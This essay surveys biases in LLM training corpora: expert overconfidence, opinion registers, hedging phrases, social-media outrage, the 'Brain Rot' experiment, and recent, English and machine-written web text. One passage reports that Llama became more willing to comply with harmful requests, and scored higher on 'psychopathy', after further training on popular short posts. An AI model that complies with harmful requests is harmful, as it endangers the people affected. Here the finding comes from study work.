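Summaries of the book often put the point more strongly. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes Louis Menand, who wrote that experts are less accurate the more self-confident and renowned they are. A later New Yorker article is more cautious. It reports that pundits who give the most interesting interviews tend to get more coverage, but that being interesting is only weakly correlated with being accurate.

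The correlations do not show that sounding confident wins an audience. Tetlock thinks the causes run in both directions, because overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also be more eager to seek media attention. To separate these effects, an experimenter could publish the same forecasts in a confident and a hesitant version and count the readers each attracts. The direction matters less for a corpus, because confident people end up over-represented in the published record either way.

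In *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects to Tetlock's choice of questions. Tetlock left out any that experts would find dumb, so only difficult and controversial ones remained. Caplan argues that the study therefore shows experts are overconfident about hard questions, but doesn't test the many things that specialists know and the public gets wrong. The objection is fair, but it is a weaker defense of commentators than of textbooks, because columnists also skip whatever their peers would consider too obvious to discuss.

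*Forecasting tournaments* adds that the study was not designed to give people an incentive to do their best. Experts might have been more careful if they had expected a public score. But commentators seldom expect to be scored either, so the study resembles ordinary punditry fairly well in this respect.

John Cochrane, a finance professor whose reply Cato Unbound also summarises, defends hedgehogs. He argues that anyone who tries to capture every influence on an economy ends up in a hopeless muddle, and that in policy debates it is better to keep a simple picture and a few principles in mind. A hedgehog's column might therefore explain a principle well and still forecast badly. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the experts with the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years, although foxes would still have a much better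 average.

### How much opinion a corpus holds

To find out how much of this writing a model trains on, someone has to sort the corpus by register, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) does this for HPLT v2, a collection of text in 193 languages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Its classifier can give each document several labels, from nine main registers and a number of narrower ones.

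In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) give the number of English tokens under each label. The table leaves out one hybrid class. Its last column comes from an experiment, described below, that they ran on the same text.

| Register | Typical contents | Tokens (billions) | Benchmark accuracy of a model trained only on this register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description (part of Informational description) | Descriptions of a thing or person | 781 | 45.2% |
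| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 43.7% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 44.1% |
| Commercial persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 39.3% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 44.7% |
| News (part of Narrative) | News articles | 404 | 41.8% |
| Discussion | Forums | 314 | 43.1% |
| Machine translation | Machine-translated pages | 306 | 37.4% |
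| Instructions | Recipes, how-to pages | 100 | 44.7% |
| Speech | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 42.2% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 | 35.8% |

Opinion is about as large as News, four times as large as Instructions and thirteen times as large as Speech. The nine main registers, which exclude Description and News, total 2,849 billion tokens. If they did not overlap, Opinion would make up about 15% of the labelled text.

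The labels overlap, however, and the counts are hard to add up. Description is supposed to be part of Informational description, yet it has 86 billion more tokens, which can only happen if the two counts cover different sets of documents. Burchell and colleagues counted documents instead of tokens, in a more thoroughly cleaned version of the English text. They found that 5.4% of documents had Opinion as their only main label and 23.6% had more than one main label. The share of documents with some opinion in them could therefore be from 5.4% to 29%.

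The classifier also makes mistakes. In the five languages its developers trained it on, its F1 score averaged 77%; a score of 100% would mean that it found every correct label and added no wrong ones. The software that extracted the text removed readers' comments, so these figures mostly exclude arguments underneath news articles, though they still include forum threads.

The Opinion category is more varied than its name suggests. It includes sermons and product reviews, such as a parent's review of a pushchair after a year of use. In the Sanskrit part of *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a later version of the collection, religious blogs and sermons make up 34% of all documents. Tetlock's results concern professionals who forecast politics and economics, so they provide little evidence about whether a parent's review of a pushchair is accurate.

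Unjustified certainty also appears in text with other labels. Few advertisers admit that a mattress may not help with back pain, and there are as many tokens of commercial persuasion as of opinion. The opinion label is also not evidence that opinion is over-represented. The 416 billion tokens would be a skew only if opinion made up a smaller share of what people think or say to one another, and that share could easily be more than 15%.

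Well-known commentators may have an advantage before any labelling begins. Burchell and colleagues mention that since 2017 Common Crawl has decided which domains to visit first using harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links it takes to reach a site from the rest of the web. This seems to reduce spam, since the newer crawls contained about half as much unnatural-looking text as the older ones. It also favours sites that many others link to. If outlets attract links by publishing confident columnists, the crawl will favour those columnists to some degree. The ranking applies to whole domains, so an obscure columnist at a famous newspaper also benefits.

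### Opinion text and benchmark scores

The experiment by Myntti and colleagues gives developers who worry about overconfidence a reason to keep opinion pages in the corpus. The researchers trained a separate model on each register to see which kinds of text produce the most capable model. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is very small by current standards, and trained on 100 billion tokens, repeating text if the register had less than that. The researchers then averaged each model's accuracy over nine multiple-choice tests of common sense, science, social reasoning and general knowledge.

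The Opinion model came fourth with 44.7%, behind the Description model and two others, one trained on unfiltered text from every register (45.7%) and one trained on pages that the classifier had labelled as both instructions and information (46.5%). News did surprisingly badly at 41.8%, ahead of only commercial persuasion, machine translation and lyrics. Myntti and colleagues note that this conflicts with a Norwegian study from the same year, and they worked only in English, so the low rank of news may not hold in other languages.

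They also trained models on mixtures of these categories. Equal parts instructions, descriptions and the hybrid pages gave 46.6% accuracy, the same as FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. Adding Opinion as a fourth equal part raised accuracy to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Adding Narrative to that mixture lowered it to 47.2%, and adding forum discussion as well lowered it to 46.4%.

A gain of about one percentage point is small, and each figure comes from a single training run. The evaluation software gave standard errors of about three points, though for an average that weights the tests differently. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than those errors suggest, but without repeated runs it is hard to say how much of the gain was luck. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that some registers might also contain more leaked test questions than others.

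If the gain is real, the Opinion model may have learned something useful about people, since opinion writers often discuss what others want and how they react. The model did especially well at working out whom a pronoun refers to, reasoning about social situations, and answering questions that need everyday knowledge. Such learning would be a reason to hope for wisdom by default, because knowing how people react is part of judging well.

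But none of the nine tests measures calibration. A model gets the same score for a right answer whether it learned from modest or boastful text. Developers who choose their data by scores like these have a reason to keep opinion writing, but they can't tell from the scores whether the model is also learning overconfidence. The best mixture was one quarter Opinion, compared with roughly 15% in the unfiltered text, so copying it would raise opinion's share by about two thirds. Quality filters that favour text by journalists and essayists may also raise that share.

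### Counting hedges and boosters

So far, the argument that web text is overconfident has rested on a result about political experts and a count of opinion pages. The wording of the text is more direct evidence. Linguists call phrases that weaken a claim ("it could be") hedges and phrases that strengthen it ("I'm certain") boosters. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted both in the Pile's text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

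Zhou and colleagues found that people asking questions sounded more certain than people answering them. Boosters appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while hedges appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. If web writers who supply information were generally overconfident, one would expect many boosters and few hedges in their answers.

| Occurrences per million words | Questions | Answers |
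|---|---|---|
| All hedges counted | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Other hedges | 60.1 | 133.5 |
| All boosters counted | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Other boosters | 34.4 | 34.7 |

The phrase "I know" accounts for the whole difference in boosters. It makes up 245 of the 280 in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers, and the remaining boosters are equally common in both. People asking a technical question often begin with what they already understand ("I know how to do this in Python, but..."), which is not overconfident. A plain search for "I know" would also pick up "as far as I know", which is a hedge. The difference in hedges is more reliable because it remains even without "I think".

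Even explicit phrases about certainty don't always mean what they seem to. Zhou and colleagues read 100 examples of "I'm sure" in questions, and in 34 of them the writer was admitting ignorance or trying to fit in, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In 100 examples of "I think" from answers, 25 were polite instructions or corrections, such as "I think you meant to write...", where the writer usually has no doubt. Of the 100 uses of "100%" they read outside computer code, 44 were negated, often in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

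This complicates the claim that web text is overconfident but doesn't refute it. On Stack Exchange, other users can try out an answer and complain if it fails, so bluffers there run a risk that newspaper columnists don't. Its users' habits may not extend to opinion blogs or advertisements. The HPLT classifier would also probably label the site as discussion, the register that lowered benchmark scores when Myntti and colleagues added it to their mixture.

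A deeper limitation of counting phrases is that people can express great confidence without using any of them. "The government will fall by Christmas" contains no booster, yet it sounds more confident than "I'm sure the government will fall by Christmas", which at least draws attention to the speaker. In the Stack Exchange answers, a booster from the list appeared about once in 9,600 words and a hedge about once in 2,300. Nearly all the sentences contain neither, and they include both plain facts and plain mistakes.

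To measure overconfidence across a whole corpus, researchers would have to sample claims, grade how sure each one sounds, and check how many at each level of confidence are true. Register labels and phrase counts don't show how sure a bare assertion sounds or whether a claim is true. Old forecasts would be the easiest place to start, because the outcomes are known. Tetlock did something similar with 284 experts, but he asked them for numerical probabilities. A columnist who writes that a coup is "a real possibility" could mean 10% or 60%, and would be hard to prove wrong either way.

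### What certain wording did to model answers in 2023

Zhou and colleagues counted these phrases because models had responded to them in an odd way. They had given the models trivia questions, each followed by the beginning of an answer to complete, such as "I think it's..." or "I'm certain it's...". They tried fifty openings on four sets of questions, three of which contained 200 questions each. The main model was GPT-3, tested in February 2023. These models are now several generations old, so the results are evidence about how a model can absorb habits of wording, not about how current assistants behave.

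GPT-3 answered correctly less often after openings that expressed certainty (40%) than after openings that expressed doubt (47%). On one set of questions, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's..." and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's...". Openings that took the truth of the answer for granted, such as "We realize it's...", lowered accuracy the most. With no opening, accuracy on the same set was 63%, higher than with almost all of the fifty openings tested.

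Confidence stated as a number was no more reliable. On that set, answers that began "I'm 90% sure it's..." were right 57% of the time. Accuracy usually peaked when the stated confidence was between 70% and 90%, then dropped at 100%. The researchers suspected that people on the web use "100%" mainly in exaggerations or denials, which would fit the examples they had read.

They attribute the main result to the model imitating how people write. If certain phrases tend to come from people asking questions, the text that follows is less likely to contain a correct answer, and a good predictor of text will reflect this. The idea is plausible, but the Stack Exchange counts support it less well than they first appear to. Boosters are more common in questions than in answers only because of the phrase "I know", which was not one of the openings. A firmer test would train two models on text that differs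 only in who uses the boosters, and compare their answers.

The effect was also weaker in a more capable model. On one set of questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower with boosters than with hedges, while GPT-4's was only 2.9 points lower. This may be partly because GPT-4 could answer more of the questions correctly. Post-training can also change a model's confidence, so GPT-4's results are less direct evidence of what it learned from the corpus.

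In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 add such phrases to its own answers. They showed it about 50 worked examples, adding a booster such as "I'm sure" to those where the model had given the correct answer a probability above one half, and then tested it on 100 new questions. Its answers were right 80% of the time with a booster and 79% without one. Hedges were a better guide to accuracy, since hedged answers were right 74% of the time and unhedged answers 83%.

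## Writing for an audience on social media

When someone posts a wrong answer on Stack Exchange, a reader will soon reply that their code still doesn't run. Readers rarely test a post on Facebook or Twitter (now X) in this way. Its author sees how many people liked it, and that count is public.

Writing for an audience adds a skew beyond the one caused by whose text is collected and how much of it. If every adult in a country wrote one page and a crawler saved them all, each person would have an equal share of the text, but the corpus could still misrepresent what people think, because people write differently when others are watching.

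### From private opinion to public post

A nurse who thinks her hospital's new rota is unfair, but can see why the managers wanted it, would tell her husband both things over dinner. Before posting about it, she thinks about how the post will make her look, which social scientists call self-presentation. Her colleagues, her manager, her aunt and some strangers will all read the same words, so she can either write something that offends none of them or write for the group whose opinion she cares about most. If an angry post about the managers gets sixty likes and a balanced one gets two, she learns to post the angry kind, which she can do without lying or changing her mind.

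Much of this adjustment happens before anything goes online. *Am I who I say I am?*, a paper on personality and Facebook, cites the company's own research on what 3.9 million users typed and then edited or deleted. It found that 71% censored themselves, more in posts than in comments. People may also prefer to speak offline. In *Examining the spiral of silence in offline and online expression*, 652 respondents to a Kuwaiti survey about women joining the military rated their willingness to give an opinion, which averaged 3.38 out of 5 offline and 2.65 online.

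*Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* proposes that people dislike both expressing views they don't hold and looking extreme among the people around them, so they express something between their own view and the local norm. This would make a zealot sound milder in a moderate circle and a moderate sound more zealous in a circle of zealots. The zealous group's posts would then look more uniform than its members' actual views.

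An approving audience can also encourage aggression, though people often blame anonymity instead. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that during waves of outrage, commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. They think the commenters were enforcing social norms, which would explain the result because only named commenters can get credit for joining in.

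Respondents to the survey in *Silence and Noise* (2026) agreed, on average, that their private beliefs differ from the opinions they express on social media, and that they feel inclined to conform. 29.23% said that they amplify their true opinions. If these self-reports are accurate, people in this sample seem to mute their opinions more often than they exaggerate them.

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) relies less on self-knowledge. Its researchers surveyed people about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines, then examined the tweets of the 14% who had supplied a Twitter handle. The survey answers and the tweets gave distinct signals even for the same person. People may have been performing for an audience when they tweeted, but the researchers may also have misread some tweets, and survey answers don't necessarily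 match private thoughts either.

People who post opinions for approval may eventually come to believe them. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* cites the psychologist Herbert Kelman's distinction between public conformity, where people only say what the group wants to hear, and private acceptance, where they come to believe it. After private acceptance, a person's posts match their actual opinion, but the audience has helped form that opinion.

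### Moral and emotional words

The best-known work on what audiences reward concerns words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted these words in 313,002 tweets about three political issues in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. The figure was 17% for same-sex marriage, 19% for gun control and 24% for climate change, after adjustment for factors such as the author's number of followers.

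*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes the Motivation–Attention–Design model, one explanation of why moral-emotional posts spread. In this model, people share such posts to affirm their group identity, the posts attract attention, and platforms strengthen both tendencies with like buttons and ranking algorithms.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them, tweets about COVID-19 (15% per word) and about the Mueller investigation in the United States (28%). In the other four, the words had no significant association with sharing or predicted less of it. Burton and colleagues had the data to repeat the original adjustments only for the two collections with positive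 results. The adjustments reduced the effect to 1% for COVID-19 and 27% for the Mueller investigation.

Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five of the six it was a better predictor than the number of moral-emotional words. They used this test to show that huge collections of tweets are full of meaningless correlations, and that researchers can get very different results depending on which tweets they drop as outliers and which adjustments they make.

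In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), Brady and three colleagues report a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, in which each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an increase of 12% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). At 12% per word, a message with three moral-emotional words would get about 40% more shares than one with none, if the effects multiply as the statistical model assumes.

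The smaller pooled figure is the best current estimate. Registering the plan removes much of the concern about flexible analysis, and the pooled result shows that the effect isn't confined to the original tweets. Neither establishes whether the words themselves cause the sharing, because people may use more of them on subjects that would have spread anyway.

Sharing affects a training corpus mostly indirectly. A crawler that finds a post saves it once, however many people shared it, and developers remove many of the copies. But journalists are more likely to see and quote widely shared posts, and authors learn what works by seeing which posts get shared.

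### Learning from likes

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) looked for this kind of learning in the histories of 7,331 Twitter users, which contained 12.7 million tweets. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court and half about an airline that dragged a passenger off a plane, so the researchers could compare people with more and less interest in politics. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish.

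Users whose outrage had earned more likes and shares than usual expressed slightly more of it the next day they tweeted. Twice as much feedback was associated with a 2–3% increase in outrage. The estimate controls for how much a person tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week, and how much approval their other tweets received. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is small but argue that it could add up over time and across a large network.

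The effect of approval may not keep accumulating, because recent feedback mattered less to people with a longer history on the platform. The researchers suspect that these users had already made their larger adjustments early on. If so, the study underestimates how much approval changes newcomers, but it didn't observe those early changes directly.

Users with more ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict. They responded less to likes, perhaps because they could already see what their network approved of. Their networks may have encouraged the outrage, but angry people may also seek out extreme networks, and tweet histories can't separate the two causes.

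To get around this, the team ran two experiments with 120 participants each. In the first, people scrolled through twelve tweets from a simulated network, which were either mostly outraged or entirely neutral. They then made thirty choices between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. Those who had seen the mostly outraged feed were about five times as likely to choose an outraged tweet first as a neutral one. Outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went on.

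In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for the group with a neutral feed, and that group learned to choose them. So approval doesn't inherently favour outrage, and writers on a forum whose readers reward calm answers could learn to be calm. Both experiments show that people can learn what an audience likes when told to try. But participants picked from ready-made tweets and had no reputation at stake, so the experiments are weaker evidence of what people choose to write when nobody has set them the task.

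All of this concerns expressed outrage, which may not match the anger people feel. Brady and colleagues suggest that platforms may separate the two, so that someone can keep posting furiously after the anger has faded. Readers don't always notice the difference. Carriere, in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks..."*, summarises a 2023 study by Brady and others in which people who viewed a feed full of posts whose outrage is easily overestimated judged their whole network to be very angry, and came to see outrage as more socially appropriate. A base model is trained on the same posts, with no direct access to the people who wrote them.

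### How posts get into a corpus

Common Crawl can't reach posts behind a login, but some social media text still gets into training sets. Many forums are open to any crawler. News articles quote posts, usually the striking ones. Researchers and hobbyists publish archives that anyone can download, including large collections from Reddit and Twitter.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* that social and user-generated text makes up 17.24% of the Pile, an open corpus. They don't list the components, but the figure exactly matches the combined published weights of five parts of the Pile. The largest part, at 10%, contains pages that Reddit users linked to, most of which are not posts. Stack Exchange accounts for another 5%, and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, the Hacker News forum and YouTube subtitles make up the remaining 2%. If those are the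 parts they counted, the Pile contains very little of the short, popular material that like buttons encourage.

The Pile dates from 2020, and developers have since gained access to posts behind a login. In 2024, Reddit announced agreements that give Google and OpenAI access to its posts, and X changed its terms to allow AI training on users' posts. Meta said in 2025 that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, as it already did elsewhere. A company that owns a social network can use material that no outside crawler can reach. It is hard to say how much of this material ends up in a given model's training data. As Xing and colleagues point out, companies often keep their training mixtures secret, and the share depends on choices about crawling, filtering and weighting.

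### The Brain Rot experiment

Xing and colleagues hypothesized that such posts would harm a language model in much the way that trivial online content supposedly harms people, an effect popularly called "brain rot". They sorted a public archive of a million Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 in two separate ways.

One sort used engagement, classing posts as junk if they were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no reactions. The other sort used content. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait, spam or boasts about holidays and perfect relationships, and as high-quality if they were accurate, well reasoned or educational. Three human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time.

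The researchers took four post-trained models and trained them further on about 1.2 million tokens of junk or control posts, making three passes over the text. They then briefly trained every model on example requests with suitable answers (instruction tuning), because otherwise a low score might only have meant that the model had lost its ability to follow instructions.

The table compares models trained on control posts with models trained on junk posts, where the posts were sorted by engagement. The reasoning test consists of school science questions that the model should work through step by step. In the long-text test, the model has to find and combine details spread over several thousand tokens.

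| Model | Reasoning (control → junk) | Long text (control → junk) | "Psychopathy" score (control → junk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 39.7 → 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 4.4 → 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 0.8 → 2.1 |

All four models got worse on every measure in the table, but by very different amounts. The figures in the paper's abstract come from Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive model. Qwen3 4B, the least sensitive, lost four points on reasoning and less than one on long texts.

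Junk posts chosen by content lowered Llama's scores less, by 8.9 points in reasoning and 7.6 on long texts. Most of this loss disappeared when control posts made up a fifth of the mixture.

Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and brevity separately. Popularity lowered reasoning scores more than brevity did (16.6 points against 10.0), but brevity did more harm to performance on long texts. Popularity was only weakly related to length or judged quality, so a filter that uses only a post's text may miss much of the harmful material.

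The common features of popular posts are less clear. The short and popular posts contained more anger, insults, negative sentiment and uses of "I" than the control posts. This roughly fits Brady and colleagues' account of how people learn from their audience. Most of the differences were small, though, and Xing and colleagues treat them only as possible causes.

After training on short, popular posts, most of Llama's errors came from answering without working through the question. It got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong and gave no reasoning in about three quarters of those. A version trained on short posts of any popularity got 402 wrong and gave no reasoning in 30% of those.

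### Personality scores

The personality test, TRAIT, describes everyday situations and has the model choose what to do. The most alarming result is Llama's psychopathy score, which is odder than it looks in the table. Llama scored 2.2 before any of this training, 39.7 after the control posts and 75.7 after the junk. The control posts were long tweets that nobody had liked or shared, yet they raised the score about half as much as the junk did.

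Other results were mixed. Junk chosen by engagement raised Llama's narcissism score from 21.9 to 47.0 but slightly lowered Qwen2.5 7B's. Junk chosen by content lowered Llama's narcissism score and raised its agreeableness score. These scores describe which options a model picks on a multiple-choice test, and they changed too inconsistently to support a claim that viral posts give models a bad character.

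Training on junk posts also made Llama less safe. Its risk score on a set of harmful requests was 88.8 out of 100, compared with 68.0 after training on control posts and 61.4 before any further training. The comparison with control posts matters because earlier research found that even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals.

### How much later training repaired

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to undo the damage to Llama. Asking Llama to criticise and revise its own answers made it skip fewer steps but get more questions wrong. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked better, and after six rounds Llama skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini also corrected Llama's facts and logic, so some of the improvement came from those corrections.

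Further training repaired only part of the loss. The researchers increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which had nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired model still trailed the original by 17.3 points in reasoning and 9 on long texts, and its risk score on harmful requests was 17.4 points higher. Extra training on ordinary web text helped less than instruction tuning. But 50,000 examples from a single dataset is a modest amount, and developers can put a model through much more post-training.

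### What the experiment says about pretraining

The experiment does not closely resemble pretraining. The models were trained on the junk posts after they had already learned from other text, and in the most extreme condition they were then trained on nothing else until instruction tuning. During pretraining, such posts would be scattered among trillions of tokens of other text. Xing and colleagues say that their proportions are doses, not estimates of how much junk the internet contains.

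Smaller shares of junk did much less damage. When junk made up 20% of the posts, Llama lost 0.9 points in reasoning and none on long texts. A corpus like the Pile probably contains far less than 20% junk. Junk also did much less damage when the learning rate was ten times lower, so that each step changed the model less, though the model also learned less from the posts.

Two further comparisons help to separate the effect of junk from the effect of any further training.

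| Llama 3 8B after further training on | Reasoning | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| No further posts or web text | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Filtered web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random Twitter posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Llama lost 10.6 points in reasoning after further training on filtered web pages, more than half of what it lost after training on short, popular posts. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from training a finished model on more raw text, whatever the text is. Random tweets did no more harm to reasoning than web pages did. On long texts, however, web pages did little harm and random tweets did a lot, so ordinary tweets damage that skill even when they aren't selected for popularity.

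The team that proposed the hypothesis ran all of these checks, and with only four models, one sensitive model has a large influence on the averages. The team also tested a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, which lost 5 points on the science questions after training on the junk. But they compared it with the original model rather than one trained on control posts, so some of that loss may again come from the extra training.

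The experiment is closer to a developer updating a finished model with new text from a social network. The developer decides how concentrated the posts are and how strongly each one changes the model, and may be tempted to choose the most-liked posts.

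## The tilt toward recent and English-language text

Adding social media posts to a web corpus adds recent text to a collection that is already recent. Most of its pages went online after 2010, and English is their most common language. Both tilts narrow the range of perspectives in the corpus, and psychologists consider attention to other perspectives a large part of wisdom. People who lived in 1750, or who write in Tamil today, may disagree with assumptions that a modern English-speaking blogger has never questioned.

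### How old the text is

The best-known figures on the age of web training text come from C4, a corpus that Google made in 2019 by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) dated a million random web addresses from C4 by when the Internet Archive first saved each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019, and a small but noticeable number are ten to twenty years older than the crawl.

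These dates are rough. The Internet Archive sometimes saves a page many months after it appears, which makes the page look newer than it is. It had also saved only about 65% of C4's addresses. If the 92% covers only pages with a date, the share for the whole corpus could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. The text may also be much older than the page it appears on. A copy of *Middlemarch* posted in 2014, for example, would count as text from 2014, although the novel dates from the 1870s.

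Later corpora use many snapshots, but from a similar period. Most of the pretraining text for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes from 104 Common Crawl releases. *Olmo 3* (2025) dates these releases from mid-2013 to late 2024. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes 2.9 trillion tokens of English text sorted by month, from May 2013 to July 2024. Common Crawl has collected pages only since 2008, so none of these corpora can include a page that disappeared from the web before then.

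The content of web pages varies measurably with the year they come from. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares three filtered corpora, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, year by year. It represents documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together, and tracks the average position for each year. Within a single corpus, the average moved about as far over time as the distance between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013. Texts selected by different filters can therefore be more similar than texts selected by the same filter in different years.

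### Why older text is scarce

The web's growth probably explains most of the tilt toward recent text. If people had put the same number of pages online in each of the 25 years before the C4 crawl, and all those pages had survived, the last nine years would account for 36% of them.

Link rot, the loss of pages as sites close or move, raises the 92% figure because older pages have had longer to disappear. Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of pages from 2013 were gone ten years later, a loss of a little under 5% a year. At that rate, if the number of new pages had stayed the same each year, the last nine years would supply about half of the surviving pages. The rest of the gap must come mainly from growth in the number of new pages, and partly from the Internet Archive dating pages later than they were created.

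Repeated crawling adds to the tilt toward recent text. A crawler that returns to an active news site every month finds new articles each time, while a site abandoned in 2006 supplies the same pages again, which many developers remove as duplicates. TiC-LM removed duplicates only within each month, so a page that stayed online for years could appear in its corpus many times, giving long-lived pages more weight than they have in most collections.

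Books could fill in the earlier centuries, but many remain unscanned, and copyright restricts the use of newer ones. In the United States, anyone may copy a book published before 1931, while many later books are still protected. Collections of public-domain books therefore help least with the years between 1931 and the spread of the web in the mid-1990s. Most writing from those years appeared on paper, and a developer may need permission to use even a scanned copy. A corpus could easily contain more Victorian writing about marriage than writing on the subject from 1965.

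### What a debate loses

If most of the text in a corpus comes from the past fifteen years, its range of opinion is close to today's. For example, ancient lawmakers, medieval theologians and nineteenth-century novelists all wrote about how a society should treat people who can't pay their debts, but recent writing about debt is mostly about student loans, credit scores and bankruptcy rules. The question of whether lending at interest is wrong in itself, which was once central, would appear mostly in histories of the subject.

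Recent writers also share assumptions that they rarely notice, so their mistakes don't cancel out. Older text would help only where earlier writers were wrong about different things. But they were wrong about a great deal, and a corpus with more text from 1750 would contain more confident defences of slavery. Recent text is better on most questions of fact because people have learned things since.

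The scarcity of old pages may also matter less than it seems, because people keep copying and discussing old texts. Hundreds of websites carry the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and translations of Plato, and a philosophy student's blog from 2018 may be mostly about Aristotle. All of this can count as recent under the dating method used for C4.

But people copy selectively, reproducing authors who stayed famous or who said something that suits a current argument. The sermons of an ordinary parish priest from 1720 appear online only when someone scans an archive. Removing duplicates then reduces the copies of Aristotle's own words but leaves the modern commentary, because each commentator phrases things differently. These commentators write with hindsight and know which of Aristotle's opinions their readers will find embarrassing. A model trained on their commentary gets plenty of information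 about past opinions, but less text in which somebody reasons from them without apology.

### Pages written by machines

The most recent pages in a crawl increasingly contain text by language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 Common Crawl snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%), up from close to zero before 2022. The estimates come from a sample of 5.1 million pages across 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

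No program can reliably tell who wrote a given page, so the estimate depends on correcting for mistakes. Let *p* be the true share of machine-written pages, *s* the share of those that a detector catches, and *e* the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. The detector then flags

*sp* + *e*(1 − *p*)

of all pages. Take a detector with *s* = 90% and *e* = 3%. When 1% of pages are machine-written, it flags 3.9%, nearly four times too many. When 24% are, it flags 23.9%, which is almost exactly right because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. Anyone who knows *s* and *e* can solve for *p*.

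Visokay and colleagues estimated *e* largely from snapshots before 2022, when hardly any pages were machine-written and nearly every flag must have been a mistake. They estimated *s* from texts of known origin. Their statistical model lets the error rates vary with a page's language and other features, and includes the remaining uncertainty in the interval. For English they used two detectors, a classifier trained on labelled examples and a tool that measures how predictable the text is to a pair of language models. The second caught only 15% of machine-written text in other languages, so they used the classifier alone for those languages, and those estimates are less reliable.

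The 24% is a share of pages, so the share of words written by machines could be quite different. A page on which a shop owner used ChatGPT to tidy up one paragraph may be counted along with pages from a site that publishes only generated articles.

The figure also covers everything in the crawl, including pages that have been online for decades, so the share among new pages must be higher. From January 2025 to August 2026, the overall share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year. If new pages replaced a fifth of the crawl each year, about 58% of them would have to contain machine-written text to produce that rise. The true replacement rate may differ, and site owners also use language models to rewrite old pages. American newspapers seem to contain much less machine-written text. An audit of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, which Visokay and colleagues cite, detected AI use in roughly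 9%, mostly in small local papers.

The location of a site makes a large difference.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with text written or edited by a language model |
|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English detected | 17.0% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important incoming links | 27.5% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
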